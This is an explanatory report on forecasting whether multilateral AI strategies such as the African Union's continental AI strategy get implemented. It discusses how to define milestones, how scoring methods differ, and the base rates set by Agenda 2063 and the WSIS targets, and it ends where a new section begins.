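# Forecasting whether multilateral AI strategies are implemented

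## What multilateral AI strategies promise and what counts as implementation

A multilateral artificial intelligence (AI) strategy is a plan or set of commitments on AI that several states adopt jointly, through a regional or international body or at a summit. For example, in July 2024 the African Union, an organisation of 55 African states, adopted a plan for developing and governing AI across the continent from 2025 to 2030. Such strategies often include dates. The first phase of the African Union's plan began in 2025 and ends this month, December 2026. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase starts in 2028.

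Before estimating the probability that a multilateral AI strategy will be implemented, a forecaster has to decide what would count as implementation. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) gives little help with this for its first phase. It sets aside those two years for the "beginning of all the activities", especially governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising and training. Under a literal reading, one meeting about a national strategy would be enough, but most outsiders would probably expect a finished document. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Gabon's government was still finalising its strategy, after officials and development partners had reviewed a draft. Gabon had therefore already met the literal standard, but had only a few weeks left to meet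 the stricter one.

Some of the plan's promises are easier to judge. For forecasting, a milestone is a promised result with a date, specific enough for an outsider to check. The plan includes two forums on financing responsible AI between 2025 and 2030, which qualify because anyone can count them. Under the plan, member states would also promote AI startups "as engines of AI growth". This is not a milestone because it has no number, date or recognisable point of completion, so a forecast about it could not be resolved.

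### Who makes the promise, and who has to keep it

Governments can make the same promise in different kinds of document. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has the power to interpret and apply. They note that states often prefer softer arrangements, with vaguer wording, weaker obligations or a less powerful third party. Multilateral AI commitments currently come in four main types.

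- A declaration sets out shared aims. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 49 African countries, the African Union and Smart Africa endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, according to The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*.
- An action plan or strategy assigns tasks, often with dates, and usually without legal force. The African Union's strategy belongs here.
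- A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once it has entered into force. The Council of Europe (2026) calls its Framework Convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty in the field.
- A regional law binds people and firms across a bloc from a fixed day. The European Union's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

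The legal form of a promise is a poor guide to how far along it is. A non-binding plan can start on the day ministers approve it. The Council of Europe's convention is a binding treaty, but under the Council's published rule it takes effect only about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state, so the convention did not yet bind anyone.

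In the African Union's case, the ministers were the members of its Executive Council, who are normally foreign ministers. An older edition of the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* classifies the Council's decisions by how binding they are. Regulations bind every member state. Directives bind states to an objective but let them choose how to meet it. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions are not binding and are meant to "guide and harmonise" governments' views. Sanctions apply only to regulations and directives. The AI strategy reads like a recommendation because it contains policy proposals and calls for governments to act. A state that ignores it therefore probably breaks no rule.

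Tracking a promise also requires looking beyond the document that contains it, because instruments overlap and one can implement another. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, argues for reading the African strategy together with the African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection, its data policy framework and a declaration on freedom of expression. When the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act.

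Forecasters also need to establish who is responsible for each task. The African Union's strategy assigns tasks to four groups. Those of the Commission, the Union's secretariat, include writing a five-year implementation plan and hosting a yearly conference on AI safety. Member states are to write national strategies and find domestic money. Companies are to invest, and development partners (donor governments and agencies) are to help pay for data, computing power and skills. The risk of failure differs greatly between these groups' tasks. The conference depends on one organisation, while a national strategy in every country depends on 55 governments, each with its own elections, budget calendar and disputes between ministries. The companies and donors did not adopt the strategy, so their tasks are closer to requests.

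Under the strategy, member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, which means writing a joint commitment into their own laws, plans and budgets. The Commission does most of the monitoring, and its statutes already require it to follow up the Union's decisions and report to the Executive Council. Because the Commission also does part of the work, it is reporting partly on itself. Two further checks, an index of countries' readiness for AI and the 2027 review, were still plans in May 2026, when OECD analysts updated their catalogue entry on the strategy, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

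### Five stages, five answers

Implementation of a multilateral AI strategy has five stages: adoption, setting up institutions and funding, domestication, delivery of outputs, and change in outcomes. Whether a strategy counts as implemented depends heavily on which stage is assessed. Suppose a union of 55 states promises that every member will have a national AI office by 31 December 2026, and on that day an inspector finds the following.

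| Stage | What the inspector looks for | What the inspector finds (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | Ministers approved the promise | Yes, by consensus |
| Institutions and funding | The secretariat has a team and money to help members | A team of four; donors have paid 60% of what they pledged |
| Domestication | A law or decree creates the office, and the state budget pays for it | 38 states have a decree; 24 of those have a budget line |
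| Delivery of outputs | The office is open and has staff | 19 states |
| Change in outcomes | Something the office was meant to change has changed, such as ministries testing AI systems before buying them | 5 states |

The milestone was not met as written, because it required every member to establish an office, and even 54 out of 55 would have been a miss. But the share of members counted as having implemented it on the same day depends on the measure used. A secretariat that counted decrees could report in good faith that 69% of members had established an office. An auditor who visited to check would say 35%, and someone interested in whether governments now buy AI more carefully would say 9%.

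The success rate of large construction projects also falls as the test gets stricter. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% do both and also deliver the benefits their promoters expected. Construction is a loose comparison for AI policy, and the figures mix cost with time and results, but they show why anyone quoting a success rate should also state the test behind it.

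Forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For the invented office, a usable rule might require that, on 31 December 2026, at least 40 of the 55 states have an office with a named head and its own line in the published national budget. Forecasters could reasonably set the threshold at 30 states or drop the budget requirement, but they have to choose the rule before seeing the results.

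The stages do not always happen in order. Some states may have had an AI office before the union asked for one. Six African countries already had stand-alone national AI strategies when the African Union adopted its plan, so a count of national strategies would include six that are not evidence that the plan worked.

### Three ways to score the same record

Most plans contain many promises, and how those promises are scored can change the verdict as much as which stage is chosen. Three measures recur in the evidence.

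The completion rate is the share of milestones fully met by their deadline. A milestone met a month late counts as a miss, and so does one that was only 99% complete at its deadline.

The attainment score is the average percentage of the target values reached. It gives credit for getting close.

The compliance score is a grade that outside coders give for whether a government acted on a commitment, whatever the result.

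Take an invented plan with five targets.

| Target | Promised | Reached by the deadline | Share of target | Fully met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI strategies | 50 | 45 | 90% | No |
| Officials trained | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | No |
| Public datasets released | 20 | 20 | 100% | Yes |
| Joint fund, in dollars | 100 million | 80 million | 80% | No |
| Research centres opened | 10 | 9 | 90% | No |

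One of the five targets is fully met, so the completion rate is 20%. The attainment score, which is the average of the five shares, is 91%. If every government took serious steps on all five commitments, coders could reasonably award a compliance score of 100%. A critic and a sponsor could therefore use accurate numbers to reach opposite verdicts on the plan, depending on which measure they chose.

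The measures can also rank plans differently. If a second plan fully met four targets but work on the fifth never started, its completion rate and attainment score would both be 80%. Its completion rate would be far higher than the first plan's, but its attainment score would be lower.

Attainment scores can also overstate progress when a country starts close to its target. If a government promises to raise the share of schools with internet access from 40% to 50% and reaches 42%, it has attained 84% of the target value but made only a fifth of the promised increase. Missing data can inflate completion rates too. If nobody had collected figures on the fund or the research centres in the first plan, a reviewer who left them out without saying so would report one target met out of three, or 33%, instead of one out of five, or 20%.

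### Why forecasters start with past cases

Once the definition and measure are settled, the plan's own details, such as who leads it, how much money it has and how keen the ministers seem, are a bad starting point for a forecast. Psychologists have known this for about fifty years. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish information about a single case from information about the group it belongs to. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, the first kind is what one knows about its author, style and plot, and the second is what one knows about how novels generally sell. People rely heavily on the first kind, even when it is thin and unreliable, and neglect the second.

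The second kind supplies the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases make up the reference class.

People who neglect the base rate are prone to what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. They underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they have plenty of experience of running late. This happens partly because a plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. The invented AI office needs a decree, a budget vote, a minister who stays in post and a round of hiring, all in that country and by that date. Each step looks manageable, but people underestimate the chance that at least one will go wrong. Padding the schedule seldom fixes this, because the new estimate stays too close to the original guess.

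People can commit the planning fallacy even when their general beliefs about plans are right. Buehler et al. (1994) describe it as holding fairly pessimistic views about plans in general while judging the task at hand optimistically.

Flyvbjerg (2006) retells the best-known example in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and the members' estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years, and rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum. In the terms used above, the team delivered its output very late and changed almost no outcomes.

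Flyvbjerg turned the lesson into a procedure, reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, works out how their results were spread, and places the new project within that spread. His transport data suggest why this outside check is necessary. On average, roads cost 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and rail lines 44.7% more, and forecasts had not improved over 70 years. If bad data or crude models were to blame, errors should have fallen on both sides of zero and shrunk as methods improved. Flyvbjerg instead blames optimism bias, which is honest self-deception, and strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval and money. Promoters do this more where political pressure is high. Both causes seem likely in multilateral AI strategies, which ministers announce at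 summits and secretariats use to attract donors, though Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from transport projects.

The details of a plan still matter. Kahneman and Tversky advise starting from the average for similar cases, then moving towards one's impression of the particular case, and moving further where such impressions have proved reliable. Turobov (2025), for instance, questions how achievable the African Union's AI ambitions are when nearly 600 million people lack electricity. That is a fair reason to adjust a forecast, but it can't be the starting point because it doesn't show how often plans with similar handicaps have succeeded.

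A serious objection to this approach is that AI is new and hardly any multilateral AI strategy has run its course. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as "both art and science" and adds that the method can miss extreme outcomes with no precedent. Kahneman and Tversky offer a partial solution, which is to forecast a different quantity. Two novel products may have very different costs, but their percentage cost overruns can still be comparable, because overruns reflect how realistic the planners were. Similarly, nobody has a base rate for "Africa builds a thriving AI sector", but earlier plans for broadband, trade or health can help estimate the share of dated promises that a group of governments keeps on time.

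The forecaster still has to choose among reference classes. For a book, Kahneman and Tversky consider other books by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type. For the African Union's strategy, the comparable classes would be the Union's earlier plans, other regions' digital plans, and international commitments of any kind with target dates. The Union's earlier plans involve the same secretariat and the same 55 governments, but there are few such plans. International commitments are plentiful but vary widely. A cautious forecaster would take a base rate from each class and treat the spread among them as a rough measure of uncertainty.

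## Official reviews of regional plans in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America

Much of what is known about regional bodies' earlier plans comes from the bodies' own reviews. The African Union has published detailed scores for Agenda 2063, a fifty-year development plan made up of five ten-year plans. The first ran from 2014 to 2023, although heads of state endorsed it only in June 2015. Its 20 goals included higher incomes, better schools, peace, culture and continental trade.

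Judging by its headline scores, Agenda 2063 started slowly and then sped up. The African Union's *First Continental Report on the Implementation of Agenda 2063* (2020) gave the continent a score of 32% against the targets for 2019, with 31 of the 55 member states reporting. The *Deuxième rapport continental sur la mise en œuvre de l'Agenda 2063* (2022), from the Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, put the score at 51% against the targets for 2021, with 38 states reporting. AUDA-NEPAD produces these reports with the African Union Commission.

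These percentages are attainment scores, but readers often take them for completion rates. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Assessing Progress on Africa's 2063 Agenda* (2026) describes the result as just over half of the plan's "targeted milestones" achieved. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Assessing progress after the first decade (2014-2023) of Agenda 2063* (2024) states that ten countries implemented 50% or more of the goals. The completion rate was probably much lower than the official score.

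### How the African Union calculates the score

Each government fills in a template with its own approved data. Officials cut an original list of 140 indicators to 66 core indicators for the first round and later revised the number to 70, according to Statistics Botswana's *Agenda 2063 'The Africa We Want'* (2024). For each indicator, the government enters a value for 2013 and a current value. AUDA-NEPAD and the Commission then compare the change since 2013 with the change they expected by the reporting year.

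For example, the plan called for real income per person to rise by at least 30% by 2023. Eight of the plan's ten years had passed by 2021, so the expected rise by then was eight-tenths of that, or 24%, from $2,584 to $3,204. Income per person actually reached $2,618, a gain of $34 out of the expected $620, or about 5%. The Union's method is therefore stricter than dividing the actual value by the expected one, which would have given an attainment score of 82%.

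The table shows the same calculation for eight indicators under the first goal, on living standards. The first three columns of figures are AUDA-NEPAD's, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Indicator | 2013 | Expected in 2021 | Actual in 2021 | Share of expected change | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real income per person | $2,584 | $3,204 | $2,618 | 5% | No |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient; lower is more equal) | 40.0 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 28% | No |
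| Malnutrition | 24% | 9% | 24% | 0% | No |
| Access to safe drinking water | 55% | 97% | 64% | 21% | No |
| Safely managed sanitation | 34% | 84% | 44% | 20% | No |
| Access to electricity | 51% | 72% | 64% | 62% | No |
| Access to the internet | 45% | 63% | 72% | 150% | Yes |
| City residents in slums or inadequate housing | 49% | 45% | 45% | 100% | Yes |

The next step is to average the target scores in each priority area. In a worked example on education in AUDA-NEPAD's *Guidance Notes for Preparing Country-level Reports on the Implementation of Agenda 2063* (2021), targets scored at 11%, 71%, 40% and 28% give 37% for the priority area. Priority-area scores are then combined into scores for goals, then for seven broad "aspirations", and finally for countries, regions and the continent.

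When results are averaged, one large success can hide several misses. In the same worked example, results of 83%, 84% and 153% on electricity and internet access produce a priority-area score of 107%, even though two of the three missed their targets. The Union limits this effect by capping the points each priority area can add to the total. In the first report the cap was 3.57 points out of 100, which implies 28 areas of equal weight.

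A negative score for a priority area also counts as zero in a country's overall score. Uganda's result for sustainably managed farmland in 2019 was −167%, meaning that it had moved a long way in the wrong direction. Uganda's profile still shows that figure, but the overall score doesn't fall any further than it would with a zero. The African Union acknowledges that this slightly boosts countries that went backwards.

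The reports colour the scores like traffic lights, but the bands changed between editions. In the first report, scores up to 45% were red, for poor performance. In the second, red stopped at 39%, and scores from 40% to 70% were orange, for moderately good performance. Education scored 44% in 2021, so it was orange under the new bands but would have been red under the old ones. Comparisons between the two reports should therefore use the scores rather than the colours.

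### Missing data and the jump from 32% to 51%

The biggest weakness in the scores is the handling of missing data. In the second report, if a government left an indicator blank or gave only one of the two values, AUDA-NEPAD counted its performance on that indicator as zero. It made exceptions for indicators that could not apply, such as high-speed rail on islands. The first report is less clear, because the Union describes leaving such values out of the calculation but also concludes that data gaps lowered the scores.

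Because missing data counts as zero, a country can raise its score just by reporting more data. Suppose a country is halfway to each of ten targets but has data for only six. Its score is 30%. If it supplies the missing data before the next report, its score rises to 50%, even though it is no closer to any target.

Something like this seems to have happened across the continent. AUDA-NEPAD attributes part of the rise from 32% to 51% to governments' greater efforts to complete the template. It does not estimate how much, but a rough calculation suggests a substantial part. If an indicator's targets rise in a straight line, as those for income do, the 2019 target is 60% of the ten-year change and the 2021 target is 80%. On that basis, a score of 32% in 2019 means that about 19% of the ten-year change had been achieved, and 51% in 2021 means about 41%. The continent would have made more progress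 in two years, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, than in the previous six. That is hard to believe, particularly as the score for living standards fell from 56% to 31% over the same period.

Missing countries affect the continental score differently from missing numbers, because the average leaves out the 17 states that sent no report in the second round instead of counting them as zero. If governments that have made little progress are less likely to report, which is plausible but unproven, the score is too high. Counting all 17 as zero would lower it from 51% to about 35% on a simple average, though that is surely too low.

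The 51% is also higher than the typical country's score. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation, using figures from the second report, lists ten countries at 50% or above, led by Rwanda with 64%, and eleven at 30% or below, down to Benin with 6%. Since 38 states contributed to that report, the other 17 must have scored between 30% and 50%. The average country score would be 35% if those 17 had all scored 31%, and 43% if they had all scored 49%. The continental figures are probably higher because they average whatever data countries submitted, so a country's missing data lowers them less than it lowers that country's own score. For a forecast about what a typical member state will do, 35% to 43% is a better starting point than 51%.

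The underlying data also have problems, because some governments reused the values they had given in 2019 and others entered extrapolations or figures from unofficial sources. AUDA-NEPAD discloses this in its discussion of the method's limits, but it gives no margin of error for the headline score.

### How many targets did the continent meet?

Neither report gives a completion rate, but the second contains enough detail to estimate one for three goals: living standards, education and infrastructure.

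The continent met two of nine targets for living standards, counting the eight in the table and unemployment, which rose from 11% to 15% when the plan was to cut it. It met none of the four education targets. Enrolment was 45% in pre-schools (against an expected 75%), 86% in primary schools (96%) and 52% in secondary schools (87%). The share of teachers with a qualification in science, technology, engineering or mathematics came closest to its target, at 51% against 54%. The continent met one of the five infrastructure targets that AUDA-NEPAD scored, the one for new electricity capacity.

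That makes three targets out of 18, or 17%. The average attainment score for the same three goals is 48%. The sample is small, and health, peace and gender equality scored better than two of these three goals, so the completion rate for the whole plan may have been higher. These were also interim targets for 2021. Still, a forecaster who used "just over half of milestones" from a secondary account to estimate whether a dated promise will be fully kept would start about three times too high.

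### A perfect score for unity

The "United Africa" goal scored highest, at 100%. In explaining the score, AUDA-NEPAD writes almost entirely about the African Continental Free Trade Area, which 54 states had signed and 42 had ratified. The wider aspiration on integration scored 84%, mainly for the same reason.

Signing and ratifying are achievements, but they come early in implementation. In discussing trade barriers, the second report notes that trade under the agreement had not yet begun, although the official start date was January 2021. The indicator received a full score even though almost nothing had changed in what businesses could do, because its expected level required little more than legal and institutional groundwork.

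In other parts of the integration agenda, many more states have made commitments than have acted on them. By the end of 2020, 35 states had made a solemn commitment to join a single air transport market, but only 20 had signed the memorandum to implement it. The protocol on free movement of people, adopted in 2018, was further behind, with only four of the 15 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to Zawya.

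The infrastructure goal also scored high, at 70%, even though its two best-known projects, a trans-African highway and a high-speed rail network, scored 15% and 10%. Mobile phone use scored 91%, the air transport market scored 80%, and electricity generation reached 193% of the expected increase. If the indicators had equal weights, capping electricity at 100% would have kept the goal below 70%. Surplus electricity therefore probably made up for missing roads in the score, though it can't replace them for someone who needs to move goods between two countries.

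### Why South Africa ranks below Zimbabwe

South Africa, one of the continent's most industrialised economies, scored 22% in the second report, while Zimbabwe scored 61%. The two countries' profiles from the first report, when South Africa had 23% and Zimbabwe 39%, suggest that Zimbabwe's government was not almost three times as good at carrying out the plan, and so that the scores do not measure implementation.

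According to AUDA-NEPAD's *First Continental Report on the Implementation Status of Agenda 2063* (2020), South Africa beat its 2019 target for internet access by 65% and its target for protecting land and inland waters by 50%. But its unemployment rate rose from 24.6% to 27.2%, and its figure for income per person, presumably a growth rate, fell from 0.8 to −0.3. Zimbabwe reported that unemployment had fallen from 11% to 7.7%, twice the planned reduction, and that malaria cases had dropped from 39 to 19 per thousand people.

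Much of this has little to do with whether a government carried out an African Union plan. Unemployment depends on commodity prices, drought, past policy and how a country defines a job. Definitions are a particular problem because the Union found that states calculated some indicators in different ways. A government could put every goal of Agenda 2063 into its national plan and budget and still score badly in a recession, or ignore the plan and score well in a boom.

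Some of the spread also seems to come from the form of the indicators. In 2019 Zimbabwe scored exactly 100% on five goals and exactly 0% on seven. Progress on broad goals such as modern agriculture or peace is rarely complete or entirely absent, but yes-or-no indicators and blank cells would produce such scores. Blank cells may also explain part of Benin's 6%.

AUDA-NEPAD cautions that the scores measure each country's progress towards its own expected level, not how developed it is. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about which governments follow through, and forecasters should not use them to lower their estimate of South Africa's chances of carrying out the continental AI strategy.

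### The verdict on the decade

The country and goal figures that circulate as the decade's final results are mostly the 2021 scores. A Zawya article, for instance, gives nearly the same country scores as the outcome of the whole 2014–2023 plan. On those figures, five of the 20 goals reached about 70% or more: health, unity, infrastructure, peace and gender equality. Economic transformation scored lowest, at 17%, and living standards, capable institutions and the goal for young people were all below 35%.

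The plan also had a separate formal evaluation, whose published conclusions are mostly qualitative. UNPAN's *Reflections on Agenda 2063 M&E Processes* (2023), a set of slides on the Union's monitoring and evaluation, gives its preliminary findings from March 2023. The evaluators rated the plan very relevant, moderately effective, and weak in both efficiency and sustainability. Support was strong among political leaders and weak among technical staff and the public.

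The evaluators' findings on money are the most useful for forecasting. Nobody had costed the plan, so the size of the funding gap was unknown. The Union's own budget from 2014 to 2021 was too small for the expected results, and 76% of it went to peace and security, leaving 24% for the other six aspirations. The evaluators also found that technical help from the Union's institutions was inadequate and did not fit member states' planning cycles. They attributed slow progress on the flagship projects to low ratification, too little money for expensive construction, and a shortage of skills.

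Later official documents are more direct about the outcome. The African Union's *End of Term Report 2017–2025*, the outgoing Commission's review of those eight years, calls the assessment of the first decade "very mixed". It acknowledges that a significant proportion of targets and planned results were not achieved, but gives no figure.

The African Union drew lessons from this in its *Second Ten-Year Implementation Plan 2024–2033*, which calls for costed plans, adequate funding, closer links to national budgets, better statistics, and incentives for states to correct course. The Commission has since supplied the missing cost estimate, $8.6 trillion, but had not secured the money and was still exploring options, including whether a dedicated development fund was feasible.

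The timing of the evaluation also limited what it could change. Officials presented a draft of the second plan to 52 member states for technical validation in December 2022. The preliminary findings on the first plan came three months later, and the final draft of the evaluation was due in July 2023. Some lessons clearly reached the new plan, since the same team worked on both. But the first plan still had a year to run when the second was in draft, so the evaluators could not have considered its final results. The African Union's AI strategy has a similar but tighter schedule, with a review in 2027 and a second phase starting in 2028.

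The African Union's science, technology and innovation strategy, STISA-2024, which followed a 2005 science plan, is closer to AI in subject and had similar problems. When the African Union and UNESCO reviewed it in 2023, they blamed the lack of a dedicated fund, a top-down design, and the lack of a theory of change, which is an explanation of how the planned activities should lead to the results. Two separate reviews of African Union plans have therefore identified lack of money and weak ownership below the political level as problems. For the successor strategy, STISA-2034, the missing theory of change is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because someone only has to write one. A fund with money in it would be much stronger evidence that the new strategy will do better.

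### Roads, railways and digital networks

Plans made of separate projects should be easier to judge than broad goals because their results, such as finished roads or cables, can be counted, though the counting is less simple than it looks. One example is the record of the trans-African highway, a priority project of the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa (PIDA), which is the African Union's main plan of this kind.

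AUDA-NEPAD scores the highway's missing links by how far governments have got through five steps of national preparation, not by how many kilometres are open. The score rose from 8% in 2013 to 19% in 2021, when the expected level was 82%. Kenya's score rose from 30% to 80%, while Côte d'Ivoire's rose from 18% in 2018 to 20% in 2020. Ethiopia reported 100%, but based this partly on its railway to Djibouti rather than on a highway.

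The high-speed rail network did even worse on easier tasks. The steps towards readiness are office work, including writing a national strategy, setting up a coordinating body and drawing up a plan to raise money. The target was 100% completion by 2021, but the actual figure was 12%. Governments can therefore fall behind on paperwork as well as construction. National AI strategies are also paperwork, although they cost less to act on than a railway and are probably more attractive to ministers.

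Digital results look better. Internet access was one of the few targets the continent beat, reaching 72% of the population against an expected 63%. Information and communication technology grew from 5.1% of the continent's economy in 2013 to 7.2% in 2020. Of the 55 states, 48 had signed the agreement for the Pan-African E-Network, a flagship project for cross-border broadband, online services and cyber security.

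Access figures overstate internet use, however. Kenya reported that 93% of its people had access to the internet in 2021 but only 40% used it. The African Union puts regular use at 47% in African cities and 26% in rural areas. Commercial networks would probably have expanded without Agenda 2063, so the result is better evidence that the target was met than that the plan worked. The E-Network figure counts signatures, which can increase slowly. The air transport market had 35 members at the end of 2020 and 37 in the Commission's end-of-term report, more than four years later.

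### Who marks the work

Southeast Asia and Latin America have longer experience with regional plans for digital policy. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has had masterplans ending in 2015, 2020 and 2025. Latin American and Caribbean governments have used a series of plans called eLAC, and the United Nations' regional economic commission has measured progress toward their goals. Both series are closer in subject to an AI strategy than Agenda 2063 is.

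A completion rate is easy to calculate for a masterplan that lists actions, but an action can count as complete once officials have held a workshop or published a guideline, regardless of what member states do afterwards. A body other than the governments that made the promises measures progress on the eLAC plans, which removes one conflict of interest. Before using a percentage from the masterplans or the eLAC plans as a base rate, a forecaster needs to know how many actions it covers, what counted as finishing one, and who made that judgment. Agenda 2063's 51% measures something else, so it cannot replace those percentages.

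For Agenda 2063, governments supply the data, and the African Union Commission and AUDA-NEPAD calculate the scores. National officials, committees of ambassadors and the team of the president who champions the plan then check the results. All of them have some interest in a good result. The Commission and AUDA-NEPAD also led the evaluation of the plan's first decade.

The method has errors in both directions, so the scores are not necessarily too high. Blank cells lower them, while the floor at zero, the states that did not report and the use of signatures as evidence raise them. Governments may also choose flattering figures when several are available. To measure the net bias, someone independent would have to score the same targets for the same years from other data and compare the results. The Union's published method includes no such comparison.

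The closest outside check is a United Nations report on 51 targets from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's own goals for 2030. It found Africa progressing on three, going backwards on eight and stagnating on the rest. This is much worse than 51%, but the comparison is loose because the targets are different, and a country can move forward too slowly to count as progressing in the UN report while still earning partial credit in the other review. The gap is a reason to treat the 51% with caution, but it can't be used to calculate a corrected figure.

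A small error in an official document can make implementation look further along than it is. The African Union's second ten-year plan celebrates the "ratification" of the free trade agreement by 54 of the 55 member states in record time, but according to the Union's own earlier report, 54 had signed and 42 had ratified. A reader who relied on the plan would count 12 more countries as having ratified than the earlier report supports.

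Self-reviews are more reliable about actions that headquarters can observe directly, such as whether a government submitted a document. Of the African Union's 55 member states, 31 (56%) submitted progress reports in the first round and 38 (69%) in the second, and 40 (73%) prepared national consultation reports for the second ten-year plan. The Union gave technical help with all of these reports and financial help with the consultations. The same 55 governments are now supposed to write national AI strategies. A progress report takes much less work than a national strategy and in many countries needs no cabinet approval, so 73% is probably closer to a ceiling than to a central estimate for the share that will finish a strategy on time.

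## Target statistics from the World Summit on the Information Society

Agenda 2063 covers subjects from peace to sanitation, so its record is only a loose guide to plans about technology. The World Summit on the Information Society is a closer comparison. This United Nations summit on digital technology met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Its targets expired in 2015, and UN agencies have reviewed the results ten and twenty years after the summit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, was the summit's secretariat and has done much of the measuring.

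Governments adopted ITU's *Plan of Action* (2003) in Geneva. Its eleven action lines cover fields of work such as infrastructure, training, cyber security, media and ethics, but they contain no numerical targets. Under the infrastructure line, governments should "support an enabling and competitive environment", which is too vague to be a milestone.

The plan also has ten targets for 2015, which governments labelled "indicative". Most are about connecting places, such as villages, schools and hospitals. Only one sets a partial threshold, which is that more than half the world's people should have digital technology "within their reach". Governments left each country to set more specific targets.

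Governments, companies and UN agencies shared responsibility for the targets. In the Tunis Agenda, governments took the leading role in their own countries but committed only to "working towards achieving" the targets. They encouraged any country without a national digital strategy to write one before 2010, and looked to companies for innovation and investment. Each action line has a lead UN agency, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Report* (2025), such as the World Health Organization for digital health and UNESCO for media. These agencies coordinate and advise but don't build phone networks or pay teachers.

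### The ten targets in 2014

A partnership of international organisations published the final review of the targets in 2014, using data mostly from 2012 and 2013. The review's last chapter, ITU's *Conclusions and way forward*, describes degrees of progress more often than it gives a verdict, so the verdicts below are based on the following definitions. "Partly met" means that some countries, or some of the indicators, had reached the target. "Could not be judged" means the data did not measure what governments had promised, or the promise had no threshold.

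| Target for 2015 | What the data showed | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connect villages | Basic mobile signal likely to reach all rural communities by 2015; very few rural households in developing countries had internet access | Partly met |
| Connect schools and universities | Nearly all schools online in developed countries; wide variation elsewhere | Partly met |
| Connect research centres | Typically 100% where countries had data, with a few exceptions | Partly met |
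| Connect libraries, museums, post offices and archives | All or nearly all libraries had broadband in almost half of 30 countries; at least 90% of post offices had it in a fifth of 74 countries | Partly met |
| Connect hospitals and health centres | Almost 80% of responding countries had connected at least three-quarters of their hospitals; 65% had done so for health centres | Partly met |
| Connect government departments and set up websites | Every country had a central government website; little data on the rest | Partly met |
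| Adapt all school curricula | Figures on teacher training and computer-assisted teaching, but none on curricula | Could not be judged |
| Television and radio for everyone | About 80% of the world's households had a television, but only 42% in Africa | Partly met |
| Help all languages to be present online | English fell from 46% to 15% of Wikipedia articles; no reliable count of users by language | Could not be judged |
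| Digital technology within reach of more than half the world | Phones had passed the threshold in most countries with data; almost 40% of people used the internet | Partly met |

On this reading, none of the ten targets had been fully met a year before the deadline. Partly meeting a target is also a modest achievement. A target to connect every school in the world is bound to be partly met, because some countries would have connected their schools anyway.

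The reviewers also had to interpret the targets, and in doing so they changed several of them. "Connect villages" became "all villages", which is much harder. The target for government departments originally covered both local and central government, but the review covers only central government. The last target gained a second condition, that people should "make use of" the technology as well as have it within reach. A forecast in 2003 that this target would be met could reasonably be judged correct under the original wording, because of the spread of mobile phones, but incorrect under the 2014 wording.

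### The near miss on access

The target on access is the closest the plan comes to a proper milestone, and the review measured it in five ways. The three phone measures showed good results. Mobile subscriptions had risen from one for every five people in 2003 to almost one each in 2013. Among countries with data, most had a phone in at least half of households, and all had at least half of people using a mobile. The two internet measures fell short of 50%, with almost 40% of people and 41% of households online.

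Counts of mobile subscriptions overstate how many people have phones, since one person can hold several subscriptions. By 2024 there were more than 9 billion subscriptions, more than the number of people in the world, but the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) reports that 82% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

In 2013, about 40% of people used the internet, against a target of 50%, so the attainment score was about 80%. But about one person in eight was already online in 2003. Measured from that baseline, the world had made 73% of the promised increase in 83% of the time allowed.

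ITU nonetheless expected internet use to get close to 50% by the end of 2014 if growth continued at 3% a year. Adding three percentage points a year to the 2013 figure of 40% gives only 43% at the end of 2014 and 46% at the end of 2015, and increasing the number of users by 3% a year would give less. A straight line between the 2013 figure and the 68% that ITU reports for 2024 gives about 45% for 2015 and passes 50% in about 2017, so the world probably reached the target roughly two years late. ITU's projection, made with two years to go, was too optimistic even on its own assumptions, which is a reason for caution when a secretariat describes a target as nearly met.

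A world average can also pass a threshold while groups of countries stay far below it. According to the UN General Assembly, 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Low-income countries were still less than halfway to a target set for 2015.

### Targets that nobody measured

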